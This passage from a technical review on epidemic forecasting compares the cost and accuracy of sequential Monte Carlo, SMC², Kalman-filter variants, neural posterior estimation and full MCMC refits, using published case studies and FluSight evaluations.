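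The trouble is that one particle now has most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The effective sample size starts at 4, then falls to 2.9 after day 1 and 1.3 after day 2. By then, the four particles carry little more information than one. If the forecaster did nothing, the posterior would soon shrink to a single growth rate.

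The usual remedy starts when the effective sample size drops below half the number of particles, which here happens on day 2. The forecaster resamples by drawing four new particles from the old ones, with probabilities equal to the old weights, and gives the new particles equal weights. Resampling removes the unlikely particles but creates duplicates, and there is a 56% chance that all four draws pick the 10% particle. The forecaster therefore runs a few MCMC steps separately on each copy to spread the copies out again.

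### Why the moves cost so much

Most of the computing goes into those MCMC steps, or moves. Suppose a copy with a growth rate of 10% proposes a move to 11%. The Metropolis rule compares how well the two rates fit all the reports. No particle has had a growth rate of 11% before, so the computer has to run the model at that rate from the start of the epidemic.

Lin and colleagues' New York fit on 21 June 2020 solved the model 400,000 times over about 120 days, or about 48 million simulated days. With 10,000 particles, reweighting for one new day of data would take 10,000 simulated days. Ten MCMC steps per particle, each re-solving the model over the full 120 days, would add 12 million, a quarter of the full refit. At 40 steps per particle, sequential Monte Carlo would no longer save any computation.

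As the series grows, each new report changes the posterior less, so sequential Monte Carlo resamples less often, although each move takes more computation. The particles can also move independently, so a cluster can share them among hundreds of processors, which a single MCMC chain doesn't allow.

Moves that use all the data also pull the particles back towards the exact posterior, which limits the build-up of errors that Lin and colleagues expected from a chain of approximate formulas.

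### Influenza in England and a sudden change in reporting

*Efficient real-time monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic* (Birrell, Wernisch and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on simulated data resembling the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. The SEIR model had seven age groups and used blood surveys of immunity together with either confirmed cases or visits to general practitioners. Because the visits included people with other illnesses, that version also used swab tests to estimate how many had pandemic influenza.

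The reference method, MCMC, took 700,000 iterations, more than 6 million model evaluations, and almost four hours on an eight-processor desktop computer to fit all 245 days. That is fast enough for a daily forecast, but it leaves little time to try another version of the model or repeat a failed run.

To make the simulation hard, the team included a public health intervention on day 83 that changed how infections turned into reports, as had happened in 2009. The intervention changed the share of infections that appeared in the data and the amount of reporting noise. In the version with doctor visits, the number of visits for other illnesses also jumped. The model was given the date of the change but had to estimate the new values from the reports that followed.

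The basic sequential method worked well while nothing unusual happened. With confirmed cases, it needed between 3,000 and 27,000 likelihood evaluations a day, a tiny fraction of the MCMC total, and its growth rate estimates closely matched those from MCMC on day 70. After day 83, its posterior diverged from MCMC's because the new parameters had wide priors, so few particles were near the right values when the first informative reports came in. With confirmed cases, the two posteriors agreed again only around day 100, and with doctor visits they still disagreed on day 120.

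The effective sample size did not reveal the failure. If the copies of one particle each take a tiny step, they all differ and have equal weights, so the formula gives its maximum value. But the particles are still bunched together and carry little more information than the original.

Birrell and colleagues made three changes:

1. They introduced a surprising report gradually, by raising its likelihood to a power below 1, and moved the particles before adding the rest. In the four-particle example, using the square root of the day-2 likelihoods leaves an effective sample size of 1.9 instead of 1.3.
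2. They combined two kinds of proposal. One draws a completely new value from a Gaussian fitted to all the particles, which breaks up the clusters. The other takes a small step from the current value.
3. They kept moving the particles until copies of the same parent resembled each other hardly more than they resembled the rest. To measure this they compared the total number of infections that each particle predicted.

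With confirmed cases, the improved method still differed from MCMC on the first three days after the change. From the fourth day, day 87, its best version differed from the MCMC reference no more than one MCMC run typically differs from another, and this still held on day 120. Reaching this agreement on the fourth day rather than about the seventeenth is a large improvement.

The doctor-visit data were harder to handle. On day 89 the acceptance rate of the Gaussian proposals fell to 0.3%, and each particle needed more than 250 proposals, because one noise parameter was poorly determined and had a skewed posterior. When the team proposed values for the noise parameters separately, acceptance rose to about 10%. The time savings can therefore disappear in the days after an abrupt change, when forecasters most want a quick answer.

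On days 85 and 86, several combinations of the doctor-visit parameters fitted about equally well. The single MCMC chain explored only some of these combinations, while the particles started out spread across them and covered them all. Disagreement between the methods on these parameters was therefore not evidence against the sequential method.

The sequential method was faster than MCMC even on day 84, its slowest day, and its run time was negligible on days without moves. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the particles ran on 255 processors and MCMC on eight. Birrell and colleagues also say that a more sophisticated MCMC algorithm would have been a fairer test. The trend is more convincing, since the sequential method's run time fell as data accumulated while MCMC's rose.

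Sequential Monte Carlo also produces two useful numbers as by-products. The average of the particles' likelihoods, weighted as they were before the update, is the probability that the model gave to today's report, and a forecaster can use it to score every one-day forecast. The second number is the effective sample size, and a sudden fall in it can be a sign that the model no longer fits. Like Lin and colleagues' anomalies, such a fall occurs when the forecast made a report improbable, but it does not distinguish a change in transmission from a change in reporting.

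### Foot-and-mouth disease and hidden infections

Some epidemic models follow individual units, such as farms. Welding and Neal (2019), in *Real time analysis of epidemic data*, modelled the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Cumbria, England, farm by farm. The chance that one farm infected another depended on the distance between them and on their numbers of sheep and cattle. Officials knew when a farm reported the disease but not when it had caught it, so each particle contained a set of parameters and a guess at the infection date of every infected farm, including those where nobody had yet noticed the disease.

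Reweighting fails almost immediately in such a model. If a farm reports the disease today, the report has zero likelihood under any particle in which that farm is uninfected. When several new farms report every day, hardly any particle has all of them infected, and all the weights can fall to zero at once.

Welding and Neal adjusted the particles before weighting them. If a particle had the newly reported farm as uninfected, they picked a farm that the particle had as infected but not yet reported, gave its infection date to the newly reported farm, and made the picked farm uninfected. This swap keeps the number of infections on each day the same, but it introduces a small bias because the two farms may differ in size and location. To correct the bias, Welding and Neal then ran 200 or 500 MCMC steps on each particle.

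They ran 1,000 particles over the first 32 days in Cumbria, by which time 386 farms had reported the disease, and compared the result with a long MCMC run once a week.

| Estimated number of farms with undetected infections | Day 11 | Day 18 | Day 25 | Day 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 200 steps per particle | 86 | 104 | 169 | 122 |
| Sequential, 500 steps per particle | 86 | 95 | 169 | 128 |
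| MCMC | 94 | 105 | 180 | 137 |

The differences are all smaller than the posterior standard deviation of 20 to 28 farms, but every sequential estimate is low. In these runs, Welding and Neal picked the farm to swap according to how likely it was to be detected that day. When they instead picked it purely at random and used only 200 steps, they overestimated the hidden infections on days 25 and 32.

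The weekly MCMC run took 1.5 million iterations. The sequential update moved 1,000 particles by 200 or 500 steps each, a total of 200,000 or 500,000 steps, so it needed about an eighth to a third as much computing as one MCMC run, but it ran every day. In a separate study of smaller simulated epidemics, Welding and Neal ran MCMC with 60,000 iterations every fifth day. Over five days, the sequential method took 125,000 or 250,000 steps, depending on the setting, which is two to four times as much computing. It finished sooner only with five or ten processors. Daily MCMC runs would have taken 300,000 iterations over the same five days, more than the sequential method used in either setting.

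The recursion assumes that the parameters are constant, but at least one may have changed here. The MCMC estimate of how steeply the risk of infection fell with distance rose by about half between day 11 and day 32. Welding and Neal suggest that control measures were increasingly preventing long-range spread. A sequential method with constant parameters doesn't solve this problem, because it approximates the same posterior as a full refit and so has the same bias towards the past.

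### A particle filter inside each particle

In the models so far, a formula gave the likelihood once the forecaster had chosen the parameters (and, for the farms, the infection dates). But in a stochastic model, one set of parameter values can produce many different epidemics, and the likelihood of a report is an average over all of them.

A particle filter estimates that average. It simulates, say, 200 epidemics with the same parameters, weights each by how well it matches today's report, and takes the mean weight as the likelihood. It then resamples the epidemics and runs them forward to the next day. Sequential Monte Carlo squared, or SMC², gives every parameter particle its own such filter.

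Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models*, tested the method on simulated outbreaks lasting 100 days, using 400 parameter particles with 200 epidemics each. Each new report requires simulating 80,000 epidemics for one more day. When the particles have to move, the method makes five proposals for each, and every proposal requires running a new filter over the whole history. On day 100, these moves require 40 million simulated days, 500 times as many as an update without moves.

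They therefore tried a shortcut in which the moves use only a fixed window of recent reports. The table shows how much faster this was than the standard method over the 100 days.

| Window used for moves | Constant transmission rate | Changing transmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 40 days | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 60 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 80 days | 1.0 times | 1.1 times |

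The gain was larger when transmission changed because the particles had to move more often late in the series, where the window leaves out the most data.

Temfack and Wyse justify the window by assuming that the current and proposed parameters fit the older reports about equally well, so the likelihood terms for those reports cancel in the acceptance ratio. The assumption is only approximately true, and each move with a short window discards some of the information in the older reports. With constant transmission and a 20-day window, the 95% credible interval for the rate of leaving the exposed stage (true value 0.33 per day) was 0.23 to 0.65, compared with 0.24 to 0.55 under the standard method. Most of the other intervals differed much less.

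Fitting a year of Irish COVID-19 reports took less than five hours on a desktop computer, using a window of 80 days, 1,000 parameter particles and 500 simulated epidemics for each particle. That averages under 50 seconds per day of data, but the days with moves take nearly all of the time. The model let the transmission rate vary as a random walk, but it missed a sudden drop in reports in mid-January 2021, perhaps because the walk smooths out abrupt changes.

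### Replacing the inner filter with a Kalman update

The inner particle filter wastes effort, because it simulates many epidemics and then throws away those that match the report badly. An ensemble Kalman filter keeps all of them and shifts each one towards the report. For the expected number of reports, the size of the shift depends on

$$K = \frac{\text{variance between the simulated epidemics}}{\text{variance between the simulated epidemics} + \text{variance of the reporting noise}}$$

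Suppose the simulated epidemics predict 1,000 reports on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and the actual count is 1,300. With New York's reporting noise (a standard deviation of about 290), $K$ is 0.32 and the average moves up to about 1,097. Under Poisson noise, $K$ would be 0.98 and the average would move almost to 1,300. The filter also adjusts other quantities, such as the number of exposed people and the transmission rate, according to how strongly each varies with the expected count.

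The likelihood of the report then comes from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the ensemble's mean and whose variance is the sum of the two variances. Temfack and Wyse put this filter inside SMC² and compared it with the ordinary version. Both versions used 1,000 parameter particles with 200 simulated epidemics per particle, so a smaller ensemble doesn't explain the difference in speed.

| Data | Particle filter inside | Ensemble Kalman filter inside | Speed-up |
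|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated surge and mild resurgence, 60 days | 2,277 seconds | 467 seconds | 4.9 times |
| Simulated slow decline, 100 days | 3,929 seconds | 639 seconds | 6.1 times |
| Simulated repeated waves, 100 days | 3,766 seconds | 543 seconds | 6.9 times |
| US mpox reports, May to December 2022 | Nearly 2.5 hours | About 16 minutes | About 9 times |

For comparison, a particle MCMC run took about three hours on simulated data. The method needs a new particle filter for every proposal and has to start again when a new report arrives.

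The two filters were similarly accurate in the simulations, with average errors in the effective reproduction number of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.28 for the Kalman filter and 0.30, 0.27 and 0.31 for the particle filter. Their estimates of the transmission rate's volatility differed slightly in the second and third simulations, which could affect the width of forecasts. On the mpox data, the method could follow the epidemic quickly, but its forecasts did not always beat those of a simple statistical model.

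The Kalman version of SMC² has an error that more computing doesn't remove. With enough particles, ordinary SMC² converges on the true posterior, whereas the Kalman version converges on the posterior of a model whose predictions are Gaussian. At 100 expected reports a day, a Gaussian is very close to a Poisson distribution. At two expected reports, a Gaussian with the same variance gives about 4% of its probability to counts below −0.5. Temfack and Wyse warn that the filter can overstate uncertainty when counts are extremely low, and that its bias may grow if the epidemic model is strongly nonlinear or has several competing explanations for the data. They also corrected the likelihood for the small ensemble, but that correction works only if the Gaussian assumption is right.

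The Kalman filter reduces the computation in each pass, but the moves still run it over the whole history.

### Four age groups at once

Adding detail to a model makes the inner filter harder to run. In Temfack and Wyse's Irish model with four age groups, a simulated epidemic has to match four counts every day. If it has an independent 10% chance of matching each count, only one simulated epidemic in 10,000 matches all four. An ordinary filter with 1,000 simulated epidemics would often have no matches.

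The filter resamples each age group separately. Among 1,000 simulated epidemics, about 100 match the reports for people over 65, another 100 match those for people aged 25 to 44, and so on. The filter combines the age groups it keeps into complete epidemics and runs these forward, so the groups continue to infect each other. But the combined groups may come from epidemics that had little in common, which weakens the links between the groups and makes the likelihood approximate.

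One run over the 139 days from 1 March to 17 July 2022 took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores. It used 800 parameter particles, with 300 simulated epidemics for each at the start and up to 1,000 later. Error in the estimated likelihood accumulates over the series, so the number of epidemics has to grow in proportion to the number of days to keep that error steady. Each move also covers the whole series, so its computing time grows roughly with the square of the series length until the number of epidemics reaches its cap.

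A live system would spread the 11 hours over 139 days, an average of just under five minutes a day, though updates would take much longer whenever the particles had to move. The team would have to repeat the full run, which is barely fast enough for a daily refit, if it changed a prior, added an age group or found a mistake. The final parameter estimates agreed closely with those from particle MCMC, which suggests that the sequential updates themselves added little error. Both methods used the same approximate likelihood, so the comparison can't reveal errors from resampling the age groups separately.

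### Training a neural network on simulated epidemics

Another approach, neural posterior estimation, is a form of simulation-based inference that avoids computing likelihoods. The forecaster draws many sets of parameter values from the prior, runs the model with each, and trains a neural network on the results to estimate which parameter values are likely to have produced a given epidemic curve. The trained network can then return samples from an approximate posterior for the real curve almost at once.

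*Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation-based inference with MCMC, using 2020 counts of COVID-19 patients in German intensive care units. The model had eight compartments and allowed the contact rate to change at regular intervals. The neural networks for the 31-day windows were trained on 50,000 simulated epidemics, and the one for the 201-day window on 100,000. The errors in the table are root-mean-square differences between the fitted curve and the data, in patients.

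| Data used | MCMC error | Network error | MCMC time | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days from 24 April | 32 | 66 | About 1,000 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 31 days from 1 October | 14 | 86 | About 1,000 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 31 days from 10 November | 18 | 99 | About 1,000 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 201 days from 24 April | 23 | 326 | Over 19,000 seconds | 157 seconds |

The network was about 15 times faster than MCMC on the short windows and at least 120 times faster on the long one, partly because it ran on a graphics processor and MCMC ran on ordinary processors. But it fitted the data much less well, with an error 14 times that of MCMC on the long window. Its posteriors were generally broader than MCMC's, although the most probable regions mostly agreed.

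The figures for the network are averages over 16 training runs, which varied a lot. For the window from 10 November, the standard deviation of the error was 66, two thirds of the average. A forecaster who trains only one network may get a poor one and should check its fit before using it. The network was also apparently trained on curves without reporting noise, which the MCMC likelihood included, so the two methods may have approximated slightly different posteriors. All these errors measure fit to data the methods had already been given, so they don't show how the forecasts would compare.

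In principle, a trained network works for any new data from the same model and prior, so daily updates would need almost no computation. In daily forecasting, however, the series gets longer every day. A fixed 31-day window keeps the length constant, but Bazarova and colleagues start the model from the case and intensive-care figures on the window's first day, which change as the window moves. A daily system would probably have to retrain each morning, which is still fast at about a minute per area.

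### When a shortcut is worth using

Welding and Neal give a practical time limit of about 12 hours for the analysis, if the day's data arrive by 6 p.m. and officials need results the next morning. Lin and colleagues' daily MCMC refit, with a deterministic model and seven to ten parameters, finishes within that time on a cluster. A faster method would not have improved their forecasts directly, because a correct recursive update gives the same posterior as a refit. It could only have freed time for other work, such as fitting a second version of the model each night.

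A full refit also handles revised data better. Recursive weights use each day's figures as they stood when the weights were updated, so the weights are wrong if the agency later corrects those figures or adds late cases to earlier days. With a deterministic model, the forecaster can divide out the likelihood of the old figure and multiply in that of the new one, provided each particle has stored its predictions for past days. A particle filter has already discarded simulated epidemics because of the old figure and can't recover them. Refitting is simpler and safer for counts by event date, where the last several days change every morning, and in the early months of an outbreak, when modellers often change the model.

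Plain sequential Monte Carlo becomes worthwhile when a single refit takes hours, the model is settled, the reports are close to final, and many processors are available. Welding and Neal's simulations showed that much of the advantage disappears without the processors.

SMC² is for models in which chance matters, such as those for small outbreaks. For these models, the alternative is to run particle MCMC from scratch every day, which is much slower than the kind of refit Lin and colleagues use. The Kalman version is better when counts are large, because its Gaussian approximation is then most accurate and it saves the most computing time. For a handful of cases a day, the ordinary particle filter is safer.

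Neural networks suit forecasters who fit the same model to many places. For 400 local areas, MCMC at 1,000 seconds each would take 111 hours on one machine, and the network at 65 seconds each would take about seven. Because of its errors in the German test, the network would be better used as a first pass to pick out the areas that need a proper MCMC fit than to produce the published forecast.

A forecaster could also combine the methods, using sequential updates for the forecast on most days and a full MCMC refit once a week to check that the particles have not drifted. A collapse in the effective sample size would be a reason to run the refit that night.

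## How much accuracy refitting adds

Refitting weekly instead of daily would cut computing by six sevenths, without the approximations that faster algorithms need. This would clearly be worthwhile if forecasts from a week-old fit were nearly as accurate as those from a new one. Published evaluations provide little direct evidence on this because they mostly compare different models that all use the latest data.

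### Scoring a forecast

Most epidemic forecasters score a predictive distribution with the weighted interval score (WIS), which builds on a simpler score for one interval. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, give the formulas. Suppose the interval from $l$ to $u$ should contain a share $1-\alpha$ of reports, so that $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the actual report is $y$, the interval score is

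$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ y-u)$$

The first term penalises width. The other two penalise a miss, by 40 times its size for a 95% interval and four times its size for a 50% interval. WIS combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

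The result is in units of reports, and lower is better. The table scores three forecasts that all have a median of 1,000.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 1,100 are reported | WIS if 1,900 are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 800–1,200 | 500–1,600 | 71 | 631 |
| Narrow | 950–1,050 | 850–1,150 | 53 | 833 |
| A single number | – | – | 100 | 900 |

The narrow forecast scores best when it is nearly right and is penalized heavily when it is wrong. When a forecast is a single number, its WIS is the absolute error.

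Interval coverage is the share of reports that fall inside an interval. A 95% interval should contain about 95% of them, but a forecaster can achieve high coverage by making the intervals uselessly wide, so coverage should be read alongside a score like WIS. Coverage over one two-week forecast is also weak evidence, because if transmission changes on day 3, most later reports will fall outside their intervals together.

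CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), a yearly comparison of influenza forecasts, uses a baseline that carries forward last week's number of hospital admissions. Relative WIS measures a model against this baseline, and values below 1 mean that the model did better.

Repeating the last value is harder to beat than it looks. In the earlier example of growth that stops on day 20, repeating the count from day 27 predicts the trend two weeks later to within a factor of 1.5, and is right on average. Every refit in that example did worse, including the one given the date when growth stopped. But if growth had continued at 10% a day, the same baseline would have been four times too low. The baseline uses the latest level of cases and assumes zero growth, so a model beats it only by estimating growth well enough to improve the forecast.

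### Newer state or newer parameters

A 14-day-ahead forecast comes from a fit that is 14 days old on the date being forecast. Comparing it with a one-day-ahead forecast for the same date shows how much 13 more days of data improve accuracy. But the one-day forecast uses both a newer estimate of the epidemic's state and newer parameters, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

In this report's first worked example, the fit-once forecast was 229 cases, the forecast with an updated state was 365, and the refit forecast was 505. If 505 cases are then reported, updating the state removes 136 cases of the fit-once forecast's 276-case error, and updating the growth rate removes the other 140. To measure this split on real data, a forecaster would have to produce all three forecasts every day and score them on the same dates. None of the evaluations described below did so.

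A rough calculation shows how large the two gains could be. Suppose the daily growth rate drifts at random, changing each day by an amount with standard deviation $\tau$, and the reports have noise with standard deviation $s$ on the log scale. If the forecaster knows today's level but uses a growth rate that is $a$ days old, the variance of the error in log cases $h$ days ahead is

$$s^2 + \tau^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6} + h^2\tau^2 a$$

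The second term comes from future drift, which no refit can remove. The third is the loss from using an old growth rate. With $s = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the growth rate typically moves by 0.026 in a week, and a forecaster who refits weekly has errors this much larger than one who refits daily:

| Horizon | Level updated daily, growth rate weekly | Both updated weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.4% larger | 6% larger |
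| 7 days | 13% larger | 24% larger |
| 14 days | 19% larger | 26% larger |

Nearly all the gain in tomorrow's forecast comes from the newer level, while most of the gain two weeks ahead comes from the newer growth rate. The last column applies to deterministic models like that of Lin and colleagues, which can't update their state without refitting.

These figures are for a refit that finds today's growth rate exactly, so they probably overstate the gain. A real refit averages over many noisy days, and one more report hardly changes its estimate. In a real epidemic, the gain would also vary, from almost nothing in quiet weeks to a large improvement just after a lockdown.

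### Forecasts from successive dates

As evidence for their own daily refits, Lin and colleagues plotted the New York and Phoenix forecasts from five successive dates each. The next day's reported count usually fell inside the 95% interval, and the counts for several more days often did too.

Checking whether reports fall inside the 95% interval is a lenient test at New York's noise level. A forecast of 1,000 has an interval of 515 to 1,645, so even if the true average is 1,500, the report will fall inside about two times in three. The team also didn't compare the accuracy of refitted forecasts with that of one left unchanged, though some of the plots would allow it. For example, the New York forecasts from 30 March and 3 April both cover 4 to 13 April, so comparing their errors on those days would show how much accuracy four more days of data added.

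Avelar, del Coco and colleagues (2021) compared five versions of a model and refitted all of them every week, so they did not test refitting itself, despite the title *Weekly sequential Bayesian updating improves prediction of deaths*. The versions forecast COVID-19 deaths in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina over 35 weeks, using the data as they stood on each date. The original version estimated transmission from deaths and mobility data, and the four new ones also used reported cases.

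All five versions were about equally accurate for the first seven to ten days. After that, the original version's error kept growing, while the new versions' errors stayed steadier. The original did worst during and just after peaks in deaths, when it still predicted rising infections although reported cases were already falling. Weekly refitting didn't prevent this because deaths lag behind cases, and the new versions did better because they added a faster data source.

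The older Ebola literature has the same limitation. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015) presents forecasts from one model fitted up to successive dates, with two or three parameters estimated and the rest fixed at the middle of their plausible ranges. Funk and colleagues did score their weekly Ebola forecasts for Sierra Leone, which were well calibrated one or two weeks ahead and increasingly unreliable beyond that. These results show how long that model's forecasts stay useful, but they again combine the effects of outdated state estimates and outdated parameters.

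### England's Omicron wave, refitted every five days

Keeling and Dyson came closest to testing frozen parameters. They retrospectively refitted the Warwick model to England's Omicron BA.1 wave, at five-day intervals from 7 December 2021 to 16 January 2022, and compared two versions of the model. One estimated Omicron's transmission rate and assumed that Omicron was otherwise like Delta. The other also estimated how long infections lasted, the risk of hospital admission, and how far Omicron escaped existing immunity. Both versions could change the level of precautionary behaviour each week.

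With data up to mid-December, the one-rate version projected a peak of more than 20,000 hospital admissions a day and infections in over half the population. Its projections began to fall with data up to 22 December, but it was still predicting far too high a peak in mid-January. New data every five days could not correct it because the fit could not change the wrong assumptions borrowed from Delta.

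The full version improved slowly as data accumulated. It took data up to 11 January for the estimated risk of hospital admission to drop and for most projections to include the true peak. By 16 January all of them included it, but admissions were already visibly falling. The final estimate put Omicron's risk of hospital admission at 49% of Delta's (95% credible interval 34% to 64%).

The wrong assumptions did much less harm in the short term. The early projections followed hospital admissions closely until early January because their growth rate was right. Someone forecasting only two weeks ahead might have seen no reason to estimate the other parameters.

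Keeling and Dyson used complete records, which they would not have had in real time. The usual data feeds stopped from 18 December to 5 January for the Christmas holidays, so three of their nine refits, those of 22 and 27 December and 1 January, would not have been possible at the time.

The same problem appeared in their simulated SIR epidemics, even though the model was correct. In a population of 100,000, forecasts of peak admissions became accurate only close to the peak. In populations of one million and ten million, they became accurate sooner, but early forecasts were still much too high.

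The priors explain much of this. When Keeling and Dyson fixed the growth rate at its true value and drew the other parameters from their priors, the median forecast of the peak was 233% of the true peak. When they changed the prior for the share of infections that lead to hospital admission so that its mean equalled the true value, the median forecast was 48% of the true peak. Refitting can't correct much of this kind of error until the epidemic slows.

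### Mpox in the United States

Temfack and Wyse scored two-week forecasts of daily US mpox cases, starting from nine dates in 2022. Their mechanistic model was an SEIR model with a drifting transmission rate, which they held at its latest value during each forecast. They compared this model with an autoregressive model, a statistical model that predicts each count from the preceding ones.

| Forecast date | WIS, mechanistic | WIS, autoregressive | 95% coverage, mechanistic | 95% coverage, autoregressive |
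|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 269.5 | 251.6 | 43% | 57% |
| 18 August | 121.3 | 94.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 September | 74.5 | 60.3 | 86% | 93% |
| 15 September | 43.9 | 55.5 | 100% | 79% |
| 29 September | 22.6 | 25.2 | 100% | 86% |
| 13 October | 15.2 | 22.8 | 100% | 79% |
| 27 October | 11.2 | 11.7 | 100% | 86% |
| 10 November | 8.5 | 9.6 | 100% | 64% |
| 24 November | 6.5 | 7.7 | 93% | 57% |

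Neither model predicted the turn in early August. The autoregressive model was better on the first three dates, around the peak, and the mechanistic model was better on all six dates from mid-September, when cases were declining steadily.

Which model did better overall depends on how one combines the scores. The mechanistic model's total WIS is 6% higher (worse), but almost half of that total comes from the forecast of 4 August. If one instead averages the ratio of the two scores across dates, so that every date counts equally, the mechanistic model is 6% better. A hospital planner who cares about the largest errors would choose the autoregressive model, but the mechanistic model is better for someone who wants a reliable forecast in most weeks.

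The study's WIS values can't be compared with those from other studies, because Temfack and Wyse must have scaled the score differently. WIS is larger than the average absolute error in every row of their results. Under the standard formula, that is close to impossible when more than half of the reports miss the 95% interval, as they did for the mechanistic forecast of 4 August. The comparison between the two models still holds if they scaled both models' scores the same way.

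Temfack and Wyse attribute the mechanistic model's poor results near the peak to its inertia and the fixed transmission rate. Letting the rate keep drifting would have widened the intervals, so they would have reflected the uncertainty better in August. By their estimate of its volatility, the rate could rise or fall by a factor of 1.7 over two weeks. But the later intervals already contained nearly every report, and widening them would have worsened the scores. They also note that they used final data, without the delays and revisions that forecasters face, so both models may look better than they would have in real time.

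The mechanistic model used an up-to-date transmission rate and state at every forecast date, yet for a month its forecasts were less accurate than a simpler model's. Updating gives a forecaster the current growth rate, but around a peak that rate will soon change.

### When more data made the forecast worse

Refitting can also go wrong because the fitting procedure itself fails. Karami and colleagues fitted the same compartmental models with Bayesian MCMC, using either uniform or normal priors, and with least squares, which looks for the one set of parameter values that best matches the data. They repeated each fit on longer and longer stretches of two simulated epidemics and four historical ones.

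In the simulated epidemic with a basic reproduction number of 2, all the methods predicted the peak correctly from 60 days of data. With 70 days, just after the peak, the least-squares 95% interval contained none of the next ten days' reports, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them. With 90 days, least squares estimated the transmission rate as 10.09 instead of the true 0.5. Karami and colleagues suspect that the search settled on a poor solution, even though they started it from 60 different points.

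Real data from the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, which peaked on day 32, show the same instability. The least-squares estimate of the transmission rate was 0.71 per day from 20 days of reports, 1.77 from 25 days and about 1.3 from 30 days. The fit to 25 days correctly predicted that cases would soon decline. The fit to 30 days, made two days before the peak, predicted a later and much higher peak than the actual one.

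The Bayesian fits with normal priors had the lowest errors on all three of those dates. The priors, which Karami and colleagues took from earlier studies of influenza, kept the parameters in a plausible range while the data alone could not. For Cumberland, Maryland, they kept refitting well past the 1918 peak, and the methods gave nearly the same results from day 50 onwards. Priors and fitting methods therefore matter most early in an epidemic.

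Bayesian fits failed too. In the second simulated epidemic, with a reproduction number of 1.5, their 95% intervals for the next ten days contained only 40% of the reports when the data ended at the peak. For COVID-19 in Switzerland, the fit to the first 30 days estimated that almost no infections were reported, so it forecast almost no cases. With 50 days of data, ending four days before the peak, every method failed. The Swiss results deserve little weight, though, because the study used Spain's population, 47.3 million, for Switzerland, which had fewer than nine million people.

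Across all the epidemics, Karami and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals usually contained more of the later reports, but least squares often gave smaller errors. They held the model fixed to isolate the fitting method, so the study doesn't address how often to refit. Their results still show that a daily system needs an automatic check on every fit, because a jump in an estimate from 0.71 to 1.77 in five days is more likely to come from a failed or poorly determined fit than from a real change in transmission.

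### Influenza forecasts in the United States

Forecasting competitions test regularly updated models of all kinds in real time. For the 2025–26 influenza season, 34 teams sent CDC forecasts of weekly hospital admissions from 53 models. CDC scored forecasts for the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and the whole country from the 39 models for which teams had submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts.

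Only 12 of the 39 models beat the baseline, which repeats last week's number, in every jurisdiction. CDC's ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, was among the 12 and ranked seventh overall.

The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals still missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. CDC reports that performance generally declined when trends were changing rapidly. The teams could use new data every week, so old data can't explain these misses.

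Results were similar in earlier seasons. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), six of 23 models beat the baseline across all weeks and locations in 2021–22. This result reflects average performance, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12 of 39 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

Models like that of Lin and colleagues compete with very different methods. CDC sorts the entries into statistical models, mechanistic models, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and ensembles. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type was consistently best, though ensembles did better overall. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. There was no consistent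 difference among these three types in the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions.

Mechanistic models are still in the competition. CDC (2026) lists February 2026 forecasts from entries with names such as "hierarchSIR" and "CModel_Flu". CModel_Flu came from Los Alamos and Northern Arizona University, where Lin and colleagues had run their daily forecasts. CDC's evaluation excluded at least one entry whose name suggests a compartmental model, MDPredict-SIRS, because it had submitted too few forecasts. Excluding it could make the mechanistic group look better or worse than it was.

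Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google had the best model of 2025–26, on the day CDC published its evaluation. Google's approach to updating goes further than refitting. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write many versions of a forecasting program, scores them and builds on the best. In a test on COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, the system repeated this search for every forecasting period and chose the program that had done best on the previous six weeks.

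A daily refit by Lin and colleagues changes the values of seven parameters but not the equations, which Google's system could replace. Its candidates also included copies and hybrids of models that other teams had submitted to the competition. In principle, this solves the problem that Lin and colleagues had in Phoenix, where the model had no parameter for a second distancing period and somebody had to add one by hand. But the test lasted only six weeks, and a program that did well during six weeks of growth may do badly at the peak, much as a growth rate estimated from a recent window does.

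Bracher and Funk found that most of the system's apparent advantage over CDC's ensemble in the 2024–25 test came from using revised data. The 2025–26 forecasts were made in real time, so that result doesn't have this problem. But it doesn't show how much of the success came from the repeated search, and the influenza entry may have used a different schedule from the COVID-19 test.

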